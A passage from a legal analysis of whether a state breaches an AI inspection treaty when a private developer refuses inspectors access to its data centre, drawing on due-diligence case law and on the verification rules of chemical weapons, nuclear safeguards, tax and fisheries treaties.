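Most of this carries over to A and F. A knew what it had promised, and it received the request at nine on Monday. If its law allowed entry and its police were available, it had the means to secure access. A's normal practice also matters. If its tax officials and fire inspectors routinely get into F's data centre within a day, A will have trouble explaining why it could not get treaty inspectors in as quickly. The analogy is weaker on the content of the duty. Receiving states have owed embassies special protection for centuries,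 whereas A's duty to secure access would come entirely from the AI agreement and go no further than its wording.

### How much effort is enough?

If A promised to take all reasonable measures, the standard is due diligence. The tribunal that ruled against Britain over the *Alabama* in 1872 applied this standard, and held that a neutral government's diligence had to be in proportion to the risk that its neglect posed to others. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice similarly held that the standard becomes more demanding as the probability and seriousness of harm increase. A would therefore have to do more about a suspected training run at ten times the permitted size than about a missing form.

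In its 2007 *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, the court found Serbia responsible for failing to use its influence over the Bosnian Serb forces that killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The court did not attribute the killings to Serbia, because the killers were neither Serbian organs nor under Serbia's effective control. But Serbia had breached its own duty to prevent genocide, which required it to use all means reasonably available to it. What was reasonable depended on Serbia's capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime, including how close it was to events and how strong its links to those people were.

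The court also held that a state cannot excuse its inaction by showing that its efforts would have failed. On that reasoning, A could not argue that sending the police would have been pointless because they could not have broken through F's doors. However, the court required a manifest failure before it would find a breach, and it said that it was interpreting the Genocide Convention, not laying down a general rule for every treaty with a duty of prevention.

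*Pulp Mills* (2010) is closer to ordinary regulation. Uruguay had authorised a Finnish-controlled company to build a large mill on a river it shared with Argentina, and Argentina complained of pollution. The court held that due diligence required appropriate rules and a certain level of vigilance in enforcing them, including by monitoring private operators. It found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations by not informing the joint river commission before authorising the works, but it rejected the pollution claim because Argentina had not proved that Uruguay lacked diligence. A would therefore have to enforce a statute that lets inspectors into data centres, not just pass it, but the other parties would have to produce evidence that A had neglected enforcement.

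The closest analogy to an AI agreement may be deep-sea mining. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company may explore or mine the seabed beyond national jurisdiction only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure" that the company complies. Nauru, a very small Pacific state that had sponsored one company's application, worried about the cost if something went wrong. It prompted the International Seabed Authority to seek an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

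The Chamber answered in 2011 that the sponsor must deploy adequate means and do its utmost to make the contractor comply, but does not guarantee compliance in every case. If the sponsor has met that duty, it is not liable for the contractor's breach. But it must adopt laws, regulations and administrative measures, and a contract with the company cannot replace them. A therefore could not rely on a clause in F's lease promising to admit inspectors if no official had power to enforce it.

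The opinion also creates a risk for drafters. If an AI agreement provides that each party "shall ensure" that companies admit inspectors, A could cite the Chamber to argue that it promised only to make an effort, even though the wording sounds like a guarantee.

The International Court of Justice's climate opinion deals most directly with the claim that a state is not responsible for a company's conduct. Some governments had argued that private companies' emissions were not attributable to them. The court replied that the question of attribution did not arise, because states have a duty to regulate private actors with due diligence, and a failure to regulate is the state's own omission. The other parties could likewise accuse A of failing to regulate F without attributing F's refusal to A.

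According to the opinion, a diligent state needs legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism, and it must be vigilant enough to make the system work. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went into more detail in an opinion published about three weeks earlier. That opinion required states to enact laws that make companies carry out their own due diligence, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The private life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on climate change*. Under that approach, A might have to require F to keep its logs and appoint someone to meet inspectors, well before any request arrives.

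### Do these cases apply to AI inspections?

None of these cases concerned inspectors or AI, and it is unsettled how far a test from one field applies in another. The International Law Commission is working on that problem. It took up due diligence as a topic in May 2025 and appointed one of its members, Penelope Ridings, to lead the work. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, a talk to legal advisers at the Council of Europe, called the topic challenging. The first report followed in March 2026, and the Commission's online guide, *Due diligence in international law*, listed the topic as work in progress when it was last updated in May 2026.

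The debate on that report shows that much remains unsettled. Speaking as a member of the Commission in July, Oyarzábal (2026, *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*) warned against using environmental law as a template for every other field. Environmental cases have produced the most detailed body of practice, but some of their requirements may be too closely tied to pollution to generalise. A study group of the International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, had already looked for a method that worked across fields, and the association discontinued the group because it had not found one.

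A could use this uncertainty to argue that *Pulp Mills* and the climate opinion have nothing to do with data centres. I would not expect this argument to help it much. The duty to take reasonable measures would come from the AI agreement, so the other parties would need the older cases only to interpret familiar words. The tests also share basic requirements, which a state probably could not meet in any field just by forwarding a company's letter.

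One open question is what a state should have known. Oyarzábal notes that due diligence has long covered risks a vigilant government should have noticed, as well as those it knew about, and that better technology raises the level of knowledge others can expect. An inspection request settles much of this, because it gives A the allegation in writing. But what A should have known still matters if the dispute is about its preparations. If F's chief executive had said publicly for a year that the company would never admit foreign inspectors, A could hardly claim that the refusal surprised it.

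### When effort is no answer

The position changes if A promised access within 24 hours, because that is an obligation of result. If the inspectors were still outside at nine on Tuesday, A has not done what it promised, even if it had a well-drafted statute and promptly sent police to the gate.

A state also cannot meet an obligation of result by complying only in form. The International Court of Justice held in its climate opinion that when a treaty requires a state to adopt policies, adopting them as a formality is not enough, because the policies must be capable of achieving their purpose. By the same reasoning, A would not have provided access by letting the inspectors only into F's lobby at five to nine.

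Judges do not always apply the distinction cleanly. The International Law Commission discusses *Colozza*, a 1985 case in which the European Court of Human Rights reviewed Italy's conviction of a man who had not known about his trial. The Court treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result, but then examined what more Italy could have done to make the right effective. The Commission concluded that the distinction can help to identify a breach but does not always decide the case. A judge might therefore consider A's efforts even under the strict wording. But if the treaty sets a fixed deadline and the company refuses the inspectors entry, it is hard to see how those efforts could do more than soften the consequences.

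States can go further and guarantee private conduct. A "specific undertaking or guarantee", as the International Law Commission calls it, displaces the ordinary rules of attribution. An AI agreement could provide that each party answers for a refusal by any developer on its territory as if the refusal were its own. A would then gain nothing by arguing that F is independent.

A promise to prevent an event and a promise of access are also breached at different times. Under Article 14 of the text adopted by the International Law Commission (2001), a state breaches an obligation to prevent an event when the event occurs. If A promised to prevent training runs above the limit but never supervised anyone, it would breach that promise only when somebody exceeded the limit. If A promised access, it would breach that promise once the deadline passed without access, even if F had trained nothing unlawful.

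### Force majeure, necessity and impossibility

A state that has missed a promised result can still plead a circumstance precluding wrongfulness. The best known is force majeure, under Article 23, which requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event that is beyond the state's control and makes performance materially impossible.

F's locked gate ordinarily meets none of these conditions, because police can open it. The International Law Commission observes that many pleas of force majeure have failed because performance had become harder but was still possible. France lost on this point in 1990. Two of its agents had helped sink the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*, and France had agreed with New Zealand to keep them on a Pacific atoll for three years, but it flew one of them home early for medical treatment. The arbitrators held that force majeure required impossibility, not just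 a burden.

Under Article 23, a state also cannot plead force majeure if it caused the situation, alone or together with other causes, or if it assumed the risk of it. The International Law Commission says that force majeure does not cover situations a state caused by its own neglect or default. If A's officials could not enter because parliament had never given them the power, A itself caused the impossibility. The plea would be stronger if an earthquake had cut the only road to the data centre or rebels had taken control of the district.

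Necessity under Article 25 applies to a state that could perform its obligation but would suffer too much by doing so. Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states. A state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the obligation excludes the plea.

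A's most serious argument might be that a leak of the model's weights would put a dangerous system into the hands of criminals or an enemy, which a state surely has an essential interest in preventing. F's lost profits would be a much weaker ground, unless perhaps F made up a large part of A's economy. Even to rely on the risk of a leak, A would have to show that the leak was imminent and that refusing all access was the only way to avoid it. Inspectors would seldom need direct access to the weights, so some form of managed access would nearly always be available.

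The International Court of Justice took a similarly strict view in 1997. Hungary had abandoned its share of a dam project on the Danube, citing the danger to the environment. The court accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but found that the danger was neither certain nor imminent enough, and that Hungary had helped bring about the situation. It also said that a state is not the sole judge of whether the conditions for necessity are met.

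A plea of necessity faces a further obstacle under an agreement written for AI companies, because the International Law Commission says necessity is not meant to cover conduct that the obligation itself already regulates. States negotiating inspections of private data centres will have company secrets in mind from the start. If they wrote rules on what inspectors may see, A could not easily use necessity to get a wider exception than it had negotiated.

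The rule on impossibility in the law of treaties is even narrower. Article 61 of the Vienna Convention lets a party end or suspend a treaty if an object indispensable for performing it has permanently disappeared, unless that party's own breach caused the impossibility. Even the total destruction of F's data centre would hardly qualify, because the agreement could continue at every other site.

A would still have obligations if its defence succeeded. Under Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility (unrelated to Article 27 of the Vienna Convention), A must comply once the circumstance excusing it ends, so it would have to let the inspectors in when the road reopened after the earthquake. The article also leaves open whether A owes compensation for material loss.

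### Servers abroad, foreign owners and small states

Suppose F's managers work in A, but its chips and logs are in State B. If B is a party and the agreement assigns sites by territory, the request to visit the building should go to B. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case in 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without a rule that allows it, so A's police cannot enter the building without B's permission.

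A can still order the managers to produce copies. The United States has taken this approach since 2018, when Congress passed the CLOUD Act during a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The Act requires certain communications and cloud companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they keep it. It is therefore harder for a company to put its log files beyond A's reach than its buildings.

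A statute in B might forbid F to send the logs abroad. The rule against pleading internal law would not strictly apply, because the statute is not part of A's law. But if A had promised a result, it would probably still be in breach, and it would find force majeure hard to establish if it had joined the agreement and then let F move the logs to B. If A had only a duty of effort, the statute would count in its favour, provided A had asked B for permission.

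If B had never joined the agreement, the inspectors would have no right to enter the building. Even if A had complied fully, the agreement would have failed in its purpose. Only a duty on A to control where its companies put their computing would prevent that, and the other parties could not infer such a duty from a promise only of access to sites in A.

If F belongs to a company in State C, and the parent tells F's staff to keep the gate shut, the gate is still in A, within reach of A's police. In *Pulp Mills*, the court judged Uruguay on its own supervision even though the mill was under Finnish control. The parent's instruction also does not become C's act unless one of the exceptions applies to C.

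A has a harder task if the logs are encrypted and the parent holds the only key, because A's police could seize the disks but not read them. A could have avoided this by making a locally held key a condition of F's operating licence. If it did not, a duty of effort would at least require it to ask C for help. Oyarzábal similarly thinks international cooperation has a role in meeting the standard when a state's own capacities fall short.

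State A may have little leverage over company F if A is small, F provides a fifth of A's tax revenue, and F has threatened to leave. The International Court of Justice treats a state's capabilities as a key factor in due diligence, so a rich state with a developed administration has to do more than a poor one. But the Court has also said that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. The Seabed Disputes Chamber was stricter in 2011. It held that a sponsoring state's duties applied equally to rich and poor states unless the treaty provided otherwise, because different rules would lead companies to look for "sponsoring States of convenience" with the lightest ones.

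The Chamber's worry seems to me more relevant to AI, since a developer can choose where to build its next data centre. The two opinions also differ less than they seem to once we separate kinds of effort. Auditing tens of thousands of chips takes specialists whom A may not have, and a court could make allowance for that. But passing a statute and adding a condition to F's licence requires very few resources. A government that can compel F but chooses not to, for fear of losing the taxes F pays, does not lack capability, and I doubt that either opinion would protect it.

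An obligation of result contains no such allowances. A small state with one very large developer should therefore think hard before promising access within 24 hours, or negotiate for help with enforcement.

### Four versions of the dispute

Assume now that the agreement has been in force for two years, F's chips and logs are in A, and F's refusal is not attributable to A. The outcomes under the two kinds of wording are as follows.

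| What happened | "Shall provide access within 24 hours" | "Shall take all reasonable measures" |
|---|---|---|
| A has no law that lets it compel entry | Breach | Breach |
| A has a law but does not enforce it | Breach | Breach |
| A seeks a warrant at once, but the judge is slow | Breach until the inspectors enter | Probably no breach |
| F destroys the logs despite prompt enforcement | Probably a breach if the promise covers logs | Probably no breach |

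**No access law.** Under the softer wording, A would struggle to excuse itself by showing that its officials did everything they lawfully could on Monday, because it had two years to give them the necessary power. The International Court of Justice counts legislation among the measures a diligent state puts in place. A would have a better case if the agreement had entered into force only ten days before Monday and a bill was already before parliament. Under the strict wording, even that would not help unless the agreement allowed a transitional period.

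A state that has an inspection law may still be in breach if it enforces that law weakly. Suppose A's ministry has a right of entry but only writes to F and then fines it 10,000 dollars a day. F earns far more than that from its chips, so it pays the fine and keeps the inspectors out. A can point to a statute, a letter and a penalty, which is more than Iran could show in 1979. But *Pulp Mills* requires vigilance in enforcement, and a fine that F can easily afford is unlikely to satisfy that requirement when A could send police to open the gate. Under *Bosnian Genocide*, A could not defend itself by arguing that the police might have failed.

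The harder cases involve partial enforcement. If A had sent officers who withdrew after F's guards threatened violence, a court would ask whether they returned with more officers, and when.

**A prompt application but a slow warrant.** The ministry applies to a judge at eleven on Monday. The judge hears both sides and grants the warrant on Wednesday afternoon, and police take the inspectors in at nine on Thursday. Under the strict wording, A was in breach for exactly two days. The judge's delay is no defence, because courts are organs of the state. If the logs were intact, the other parties might have suffered little and might be content with an apology and a promise of faster procedures.

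Under the softer wording A has probably done enough, but the test is whether A as a whole was diligent, not just whether its ministry acted quickly. If A had promised to help with inspections at a day's notice and two years later still had no judge on duty for urgent applications, the delay was predictable and A could have prevented it. A would also have to explain what it did to protect the evidence during the delay. A diligent government would at least have ordered F on Monday to preserve the logs.

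**Destroyed logs.** At ten on Monday, the ministry orders F to preserve everything. It has a warrant by noon. At two, an engineer at F wipes the logs. Police are at the gate by three. The inspectors enter the machine hall that evening, well within the deadline, but the logs are gone.

If A promised access only to the site, it has kept its promise. If it also promised access to the training records, it has failed to produce them, but force majeure becomes a serious argument because the records no longer exist and producing them is impossible. However, the International Law Commission requires an event that was neither foreseen nor "of an easily foreseeable kind", and it is easy to foresee that a suspect might destroy evidence. A could have required F to send a daily copy of its logs to an independent custodian. If A had done so, and F had secretly sent the custodian blank files that passed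 every reasonable check, the plea might well succeed.

Under the softer wording, A has a good defence because it acted within hours and F defied a direct order, but A still has duties after the refusal. After gunmen in Greece killed members of an international boundary commission in 1923, a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations on when a state is responsible for such a crime. As quoted by the International Law Commission, the committee asked whether the state had neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime, and also whether it had neglected to pursue the criminal and bring him to justice.

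By analogy, A would have to investigate the engineer and whoever gave the order. It would also have to help the inspectors reconstruct the training run from other evidence, such as the data centre's electricity readings, the network operator's records and chip invoices. If A only gave F a warning and ended its investigation, it could breach its duty of effort that week, even though it had done nothing wrong on Monday.

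## When does the inspection treaty itself protect company secrets?

State A has a much better argument if the AI agreement itself allows it to withhold what the inspectors want. For example, if the agreement lets A withhold training logs that contain trade secrets, doing so is not a failure to perform the agreement, so Article 27 of the Vienna Convention does not apply and A needs no defence.

The dispute then depends on the wording of the whole clause, because treaties that protect company secrets usually attach a condition. For instance, a state may cover a machine but must then show in some other way that the machine isn't used for anything the treaty prohibits. If A uses the protection without meeting the condition, it is in breach, and the need to protect F's secrets does not excuse it.

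### Access within 108 hours

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects private chemical plants as well as military sites. Its rules on challenge inspections are in Part X of the Verification Annex to the 1993 *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The annex is as binding as the main text, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

The Convention covers privately owned sites. The American analysis explains that the negotiators could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed abroad by a company it partly owns. They therefore tied the duties to destroy weapons and weapons factories to places under a state's jurisdiction or control, whoever owns the objects there. Part X also defines inspectors' access by location. The accusing state draws a perimeter on a map, and under paragraph 38 the inspected state "shall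 provide access" within it. The inspectors and the inspected state negotiate the extent of access to any particular room.

The inspected state may learn the location only 12 hours before the inspectors land. Under paragraph 39, it must let them inside the perimeter as soon as possible, and at the latest 108 hours after they reach the point of entry. That limit equals the 36 hours allowed for bringing the inspectors to the site plus the 72 allowed for disputing the perimeter once they are there. A state that disputes the perimeter gains only time, because any alternative it proposes must include the whole of the requested one. At a chemical plant the state has already declared, the inspectors go in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

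While they wait, the inspectors watch the exits. They can photograph and log the traffic and, within limits, search departing vehicles, but they can't search people on foot or in private cars.

These rules suit chemicals better than computing. A nerve agent can leave traces in drains and soil for a long time, and a reactor vessel is hard to remove without a photographer noticing. F's engineer could wipe the training logs in minutes or carry out a copy in a pocket. An AI agreement that borrowed the 108 hours would need to add a duty to preserve records from the moment of the request.

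### What paragraph 41 excuses

Paragraph 41 is the closest thing in the Convention to a confidentiality plea. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", but it may take into account its constitutional duties concerning property rights, searches or seizures. The wording addresses a constitutional concern that was strongest in the United States.

If the AI agreement contained the same paragraph, A's constitution would mainly affect how much access A gives and by what procedure. If the constitution requires a warrant, A would have to apply for one in time to meet the deadline. If the warrant covers the machine hall but not a manager's flat on the same site, A would have to open the hall. The negotiators would not have mentioned constitutions unless they could sometimes reduce access, which is why the next paragraph of the annex deals with what A owes when access is incomplete.

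The clause would not cover most of what F's lawyers rely on. A's trade-secret statute and F's contract with a hospital are not constitutional obligations. An injunction would count only if the judge was enforcing a constitutional right of a kind the clause lists. A constitutional rule that gives provinces power over data centres would not count, because it concerns neither property nor searches. F's refusal to open the gate does not by itself place any obligation on A.

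The same clause can still produce different results in different countries, because a state whose courts treat trade secrets as constitutional property has more to take into account than one whose constitution hardly mentions property. The negotiators apparently accepted this unevenness to reach agreement.

Paragraph 41 also gives the inspected state the right, under managed access, to take measures necessary to protect national security. This may be the larger gap for AI, because a government that can't keep inspectors from F's logs by citing F's property rights might call the same logs a national security matter, particularly if its army uses F's models.

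A state may not use either ground "to conceal evasion" of the ban on chemical weapons. But on the day of the inspection, nobody outside the site knows whether the state is concealing anything, so this prohibition will mostly be useful afterwards, once other evidence has come out.

On the day of the inspection, paragraph 42 matters more. A state that gives less than full access to places, activities or information must make "every reasonable effort" to clear up the suspicion by other means. This is an obligation of conduct, and it applies even when the state has a good reason for limiting access. If A's constitution barred inspectors from F's logs, A would still have to look for other evidence of how much computing F had used, such as electricity readings or chip invoices. Merely sending the other parties a copy of the constitution would breach paragraph 42.

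No party requested a challenge inspection during at least the first 25 years after the Convention entered into force in 1997, so none tested how much paragraph 41 excuses. The reading above is therefore based on the text.

### How managed access works

Paragraph 48 lists measures that an inspected state may take to protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The state may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. It may ask the inspectors to choose a number or percentage of buildings at random to inspect, and to do the same with rooms inside a sensitive building. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a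 site.

The list is open-ended, and most of it would also apply to a data centre. F could switch off the screens that show a bank's accounts and let the inspectors pick 30 of its 300 racks of chips. The limit on sample analysis is perhaps the most useful precedent. Its equivalent would be a program, checked by both sides, that reads F's logs and reports only how many chips each job used and for how long. This would give the inspectors the figure that matters without revealing F's training methods. The chemical precedent does not settle whether engineers can make such a program hard enough to cheat.

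Under paragraph 49, the inspected state must also make every reasonable effort to demonstrate that anything it has shielded has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It could do this, for example, by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway, as paragraph 50 suggests. If F covers 40 racks, it is for A to show that those racks were not used in the suspected training run.

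Paragraph 41 gives the inspected state few grounds for refusing access, but managed access leaves it considerable freedom over how to provide it. The state decides whether to lift a cover, and inspectors have no right to remove it themselves. Where possible, inspectors must begin with the least intrusive procedure they consider acceptable, and they may not seek information clearly unrelated to the accusation. A state could keep a particular cabinet shut throughout an inspection without breaching the Convention, provided it negotiated honestly and offered convincing evidence about the contents.

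It could not do so unnoticed, though, because paragraph 59 requires the inspectors' report to assess how much access and cooperation they received and how far this let them carry out their task. What other governments may conclude from a bad report is a question of evidence, and past disputes show how governments have handled it.

Routine inspections can require less disclosure. At the broad class of plants that the Convention calls "other chemical production facilities", inspectors may see records only where they and the inspected state agree that this would help. The treaty therefore lets a government decline to show a company's production records there. If an AI agreement used that wording for routine visits, A could keep F's logs closed during those visits without any breach. A challenge inspection is different, because paragraph 42 expressly covers cases where a state gives less than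 full access to information.

### What happens to secrets the inspectors see

F might accept all this and still fear a leak. The Convention's Confidentiality Annex deals with that risk separately. Paragraph 13 lets states take whatever measures they consider necessary to protect confidentiality, "provided that they fulfil their obligations to demonstrate compliance". A state can therefore keep information secret unless doing so would prevent it from proving that it has complied.

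The inspectors must work under strict rules. No national of the accusing state or the inspected state may serve on a challenge inspection team. The accusing state's observer may enter the site only as far as the inspected state allows. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after their employment ends, and their duty not to reveal confidential information also continues after they leave. The inspectors may not keep material that proves irrelevant.

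If an inspector leaks confidential information anyway, the OPCW's director-general must punish the inspector and, in serious cases, may waive the inspector's immunity from legal proceedings. But under paragraph 22 the organisation is not liable for the leak. F would have to seek compensation from the inspector, or from its own government if A's law allowed that, and either might be unable to pay for a stolen training method worth billions. F therefore has a reason to want managed access, but the risk doesn't justify A in refusing all access, since A agreed to the liability rule along with the rest of the treaty.

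### Why nuclear negotiators rejected the constitutional clause

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faced the same problem in the 1990s. Its inspectors mainly visited places with nuclear material, which governments already regulated closely. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991, member states wanted the agency to look at more places, including private workshops and laboratories that held no nuclear material and that governments barely supervised. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a template for agreements between the agency and individual states (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026).

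The protocol treats research differently depending on its connection with the government. Under Article 2.a, a state "shall provide" information on certain nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, if the state funds, specifically authorises or controls it, or if others carry it out on the state's behalf. Under Article 2.b, the state must make only "every reasonable effort" to provide information on research without such a link, and only if that research concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of certain highly radioactive wastes. Neither duty covers other private research without nuclear material, such as work on reactor design.

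The access rules divide places differently. A state must give access to any place on a nuclear site, whoever owns it, and the protocol includes no fallback if it can't. Article 5.b also requires access to the research locations and to certain factories that make nuclear equipment, but if the state is "unable" to provide it, the state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency "without delay, through other means". The usual notice is 24 hours, the same as in A's agreement.

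This wording replaced a clause very similar to paragraph 41. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, reconstructed the negotiations from the committee's records. For places without nuclear material, the agency's staff had at first borrowed the chemical weapons treaty's wording on proprietary rights and searches. Some governments wanted to go further, and Belgium suggested making the duty to provide information subject to national laws. The staff replied that this would leave a state free to pass laws that neutralised the protocol.

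In January 1997 Germany proposed applying the constitutional wording even to places with nuclear material. Belgium, Chile, Algeria and Saudi Arabia supported the proposal, but 17 other states opposed it. Australia had already argued that states could not join a treaty and then avoid their duties by citing domestic circumstances. Spain replied that parts of the draft conflicted with constitutional rules on private property. Britain suggested that the phrase "every reasonable effort" could meet such concerns without mentioning constitutions, and the committee eventually agreed.

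Mexico thought the phrase was too imprecise and feared loopholes. The chairman and several delegations insisted that it meant a very serious effort. Their statements would help a tribunal interpret the protocol, although Article 32 of the Vienna Convention makes negotiating records only a supplementary guide. This account comes from a study by Rosenthal and colleagues. The US Department of Energy paid for the study, but it cites the meeting records by paragraph, so other governments can check it.

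For A, the uncertain word would be "unable". The committee softened the duty because existing regulation did not always give governments enough authority over private places to guarantee access. A state with no power to enter a private workshop could therefore argue, with some support from the record, that it was unable to provide access. Article 27 would not defeat that argument, because the state would be invoking the protocol's own exception. But the exception probably does not cover a state that could easily have acquired the power and chose not to. On the supply of information, Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that states are responsible for enacting whatever legislation they need. Either way, a letter reporting F's refusal would not be enough, because the state would still have to offer other means without delay.

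Managed access is also stricter than in the chemical weapons treaty. Under Article 7, a state may ask for managed access to protect "proprietary or commercially sensitive information", among other things. The arrangements must not prevent the agency from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the place. The committee turned down a German proposal to add "classified information" to the permitted reasons, after the Netherlands objected that a state could label anything as classified.

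As Rosenthal and colleagues read the record, the state decides what counts as commercially sensitive, while the agency decides which activities are necessary. Greece wanted the text to state the agency's power explicitly, but the chairman answered that everyone already understood it. An AI agreement should probably state it, because if A alone judged how much the inspectors needed to see, protecting F's secrets could prevent an effective inspection.

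Article 15 also requires the agency to keep a "stringent regime" for protecting industrial secrets, which its governing board must approve and review periodically. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that AI developers might be more willing to hand over lists of their data centre hardware if the recipient kept them confidential. She considers this hard to implement for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists. Her suggestion is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with what states tell the IAEA rather than on evidence of how AI companies behave.

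### Tax treaties protect trade secrets but not bank secrecy

Tax authorities often need records from companies in another country. Many tax treaties follow Article 26 of a model convention drawn up by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. The model is binding only once two states put its wording into a treaty of their own. Unlike arms inspectors, foreign tax officials normally stay at home and ask the other government to collect the information and send it to them.

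Article 26 protects company secrets far more than either inspection treaty does. Under paragraph 3, a state need not supply information that would disclose a "trade, business, industrial, commercial or professional secret or trade process". It also need not take measures that conflict with its own laws, or supply information that those laws do not let it obtain. A state that refuses on one of these grounds is relying on the treaty, even where the ground is its own statute. If the AI agreement had copied this paragraph, A's trade-secret law might fully justify its refusal.

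The OECD's commentary warns against reading the exception too widely, since that would defeat the purpose of the exchange. Ordinary financial records are not secret by nature. Purchase records might be secret if they revealed a product's formula, and the state should then remove the secret details and send the rest. The same approach would suit F's logs. A could black out the mixture of training data and hand over the figures on chips and hours.

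A state cannot rely on bank secrecy in the same way. Paragraph 5 prevents it from refusing information "solely because the information is held by a bank". The quoted wording is from the United Nations' *Revised Article 26* (2008), part of a parallel model. The same rule applies to information held by other financial institutions, nominees, agents and trustees. Because of the word "solely", a state may still withhold a real trade secret in a bank's files, such as an inventor's unpublished patent application.

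Governments added this paragraph to end a particular confidentiality plea. The OECD began reviewing the article in 2002, drawing on an earlier report about access to bank information for tax purposes. Its tax committee adopted the new text in July 2004 for the 2005 edition of the model, according to a United Nations paper (2005). Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland at first reserved the right to leave paragraph 5 out of their treaties, but withdrew those reservations in 2009. The United Nations (2007) took the provision in its own model directly from the OECD's.

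The 2007 commentary also offers an optional clause for states that want more certainty. The clause would require each state to take the necessary measures, including legislation, to give its tax authority sufficient domestic powers to obtain information for exchange. A state bound by that clause could hardly argue that its officials had no power to question a bank. An AI agreement could include a similar clause covering data centre operators, and could also bar a state from refusing solely because a cloud company holds the logs for someone else.

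Still, copying the whole tax model would be risky. The OECD's *Update to the Commentary on Article 26* (2024) stresses that cooperation between two tax administrations is feasible only if each is confident that the other will keep the information secret. The state that holds the records also decides, at least at first, what counts as a trade secret. This works tolerably well when both governments want to catch the same tax evader. But in a challenge inspection the government itself may be under suspicion, and the other parties could not tell whether A had blacked out a training recipe or the proof of a violation.

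### When a ship's master refuses inspectors

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 deals most directly with refusal by private persons. In parts of the high seas covered by a regional fisheries organisation, inspectors from one state party may board fishing vessels registered in another and examine the catch, the gear and the records. A ship's master is a private person, often far from any police force, and might refuse to let them aboard.

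Under Article 22, the flag state (the state where the ship is registered) "shall ensure" that masters accept boarding. On the Seabed Disputes Chamber's reading of similar words, that phrase alone might create only a duty of effort. Paragraph 4 removes most of the doubt by specifying what the flag state must do if a master refuses. The flag state must direct the master to submit immediately. If the master still refuses, it must "suspend the vessel's authorization to fish" and order the ship back to port at once. It must also tell the inspecting state what it has done.

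The only exception in that paragraph is for delays that accepted rules on safety at sea make necessary. Fishing crews also have secrets, such as the location of a good fishing ground, which can be worth a lot of money, but secrecy does not excuse a refusal. An annex to the agreement requires detailed fishing data to be kept confidential, which limits what others may do with the data after collecting it.

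This design avoids several of the hard questions about A and F. The flag state promises only to issue orders and impose a suspension, which are its own acts. It doesn't promise that the master will obey, which may be beyond its power. Nobody has to decide whether the master's refusal is attributable to the state, or how much effort due diligence required. The remaining question is whether the flag state issued the orders, and the inspecting state can usually find that out within days.

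A similar clause would require A to order F to admit the inspectors. If F refused, A would have to suspend its permission to run large training jobs and have the chips switched off. F would lose money every hour its data centre sat idle, so it would have a strong reason to comply. If A wanted to protect F, it might be reluctant to issue the order, but failing to do so would be a clear breach that A could not blame on F.

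The drawback is that inspectors may never see the evidence. A master can throw fish overboard on the way to port, and F can delete its logs while the chips are off. Disposing of evidence is a serious violation under the fisheries agreement, but the inspectors still lose the evidence. Suspension also stops only future activity. If F had already finished training a forbidden model, switching off the data centre would not reveal how large the training run had been. An AI agreement would therefore need to combine suspension with a continuing duty to give inspectors access.

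### The four designs compared

The last column assumes that the company's refusal is not attributable to the state.

| Treaty design | What it protects | What the state still owes | Who bears the risk of a private refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Part X | Confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons; constitutional rights on property and searches; national security | The greatest degree of access, within 108 hours, and every reasonable effort to clarify the concern by other means | Mainly the inspected state; the other parties may have to accept substitute evidence where a constitutional limit applies |
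| IAEA Additional Protocol | Proprietary and commercially sensitive information, through managed access | Access, plus every reasonable effort through other means if it is unable to give access to certain places off nuclear sites | The state on nuclear sites; partly the agency at those other places, if the state is truly unable to give access |
| OECD Model, Article 26 | Trade and business secrets, and limits in the state's own law; not bank secrecy as such | Whatever information it can supply without disclosing the secret, including information from banks | The requesting state if the secret is genuine; the state holding the records if a bank merely cites secrecy |
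| UN Fish Stocks Agreement, Article 22 | Safety at sea; no secrecy ground for refusing a boarding | An order to submit, then suspension of fishing rights, an order to return to port and a report to the inspecting state | The vessel's operator, who loses the right to fish; the flag state if it fails to act; the inspecting state if evidence disappears |

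## How have governments fared when they withheld company information?

Few governments have had to defend a confidentiality plea before a tribunal. The best-known case is an arbitration in which Ireland asked the United Kingdom for commercial figures about a nuclear plant. The United Kingdom won without the arbitrators ruling on commercial confidentiality, though people sometimes cite the award as a victory for it. Two trade disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) are more informative about what happens when a government refuses to produce evidence. A 2004 standoff over a Brazilian uranium plant is the closest to State A's position, because inspectors were at the site but could not see the machines.

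### Ireland and the Sellafield reports

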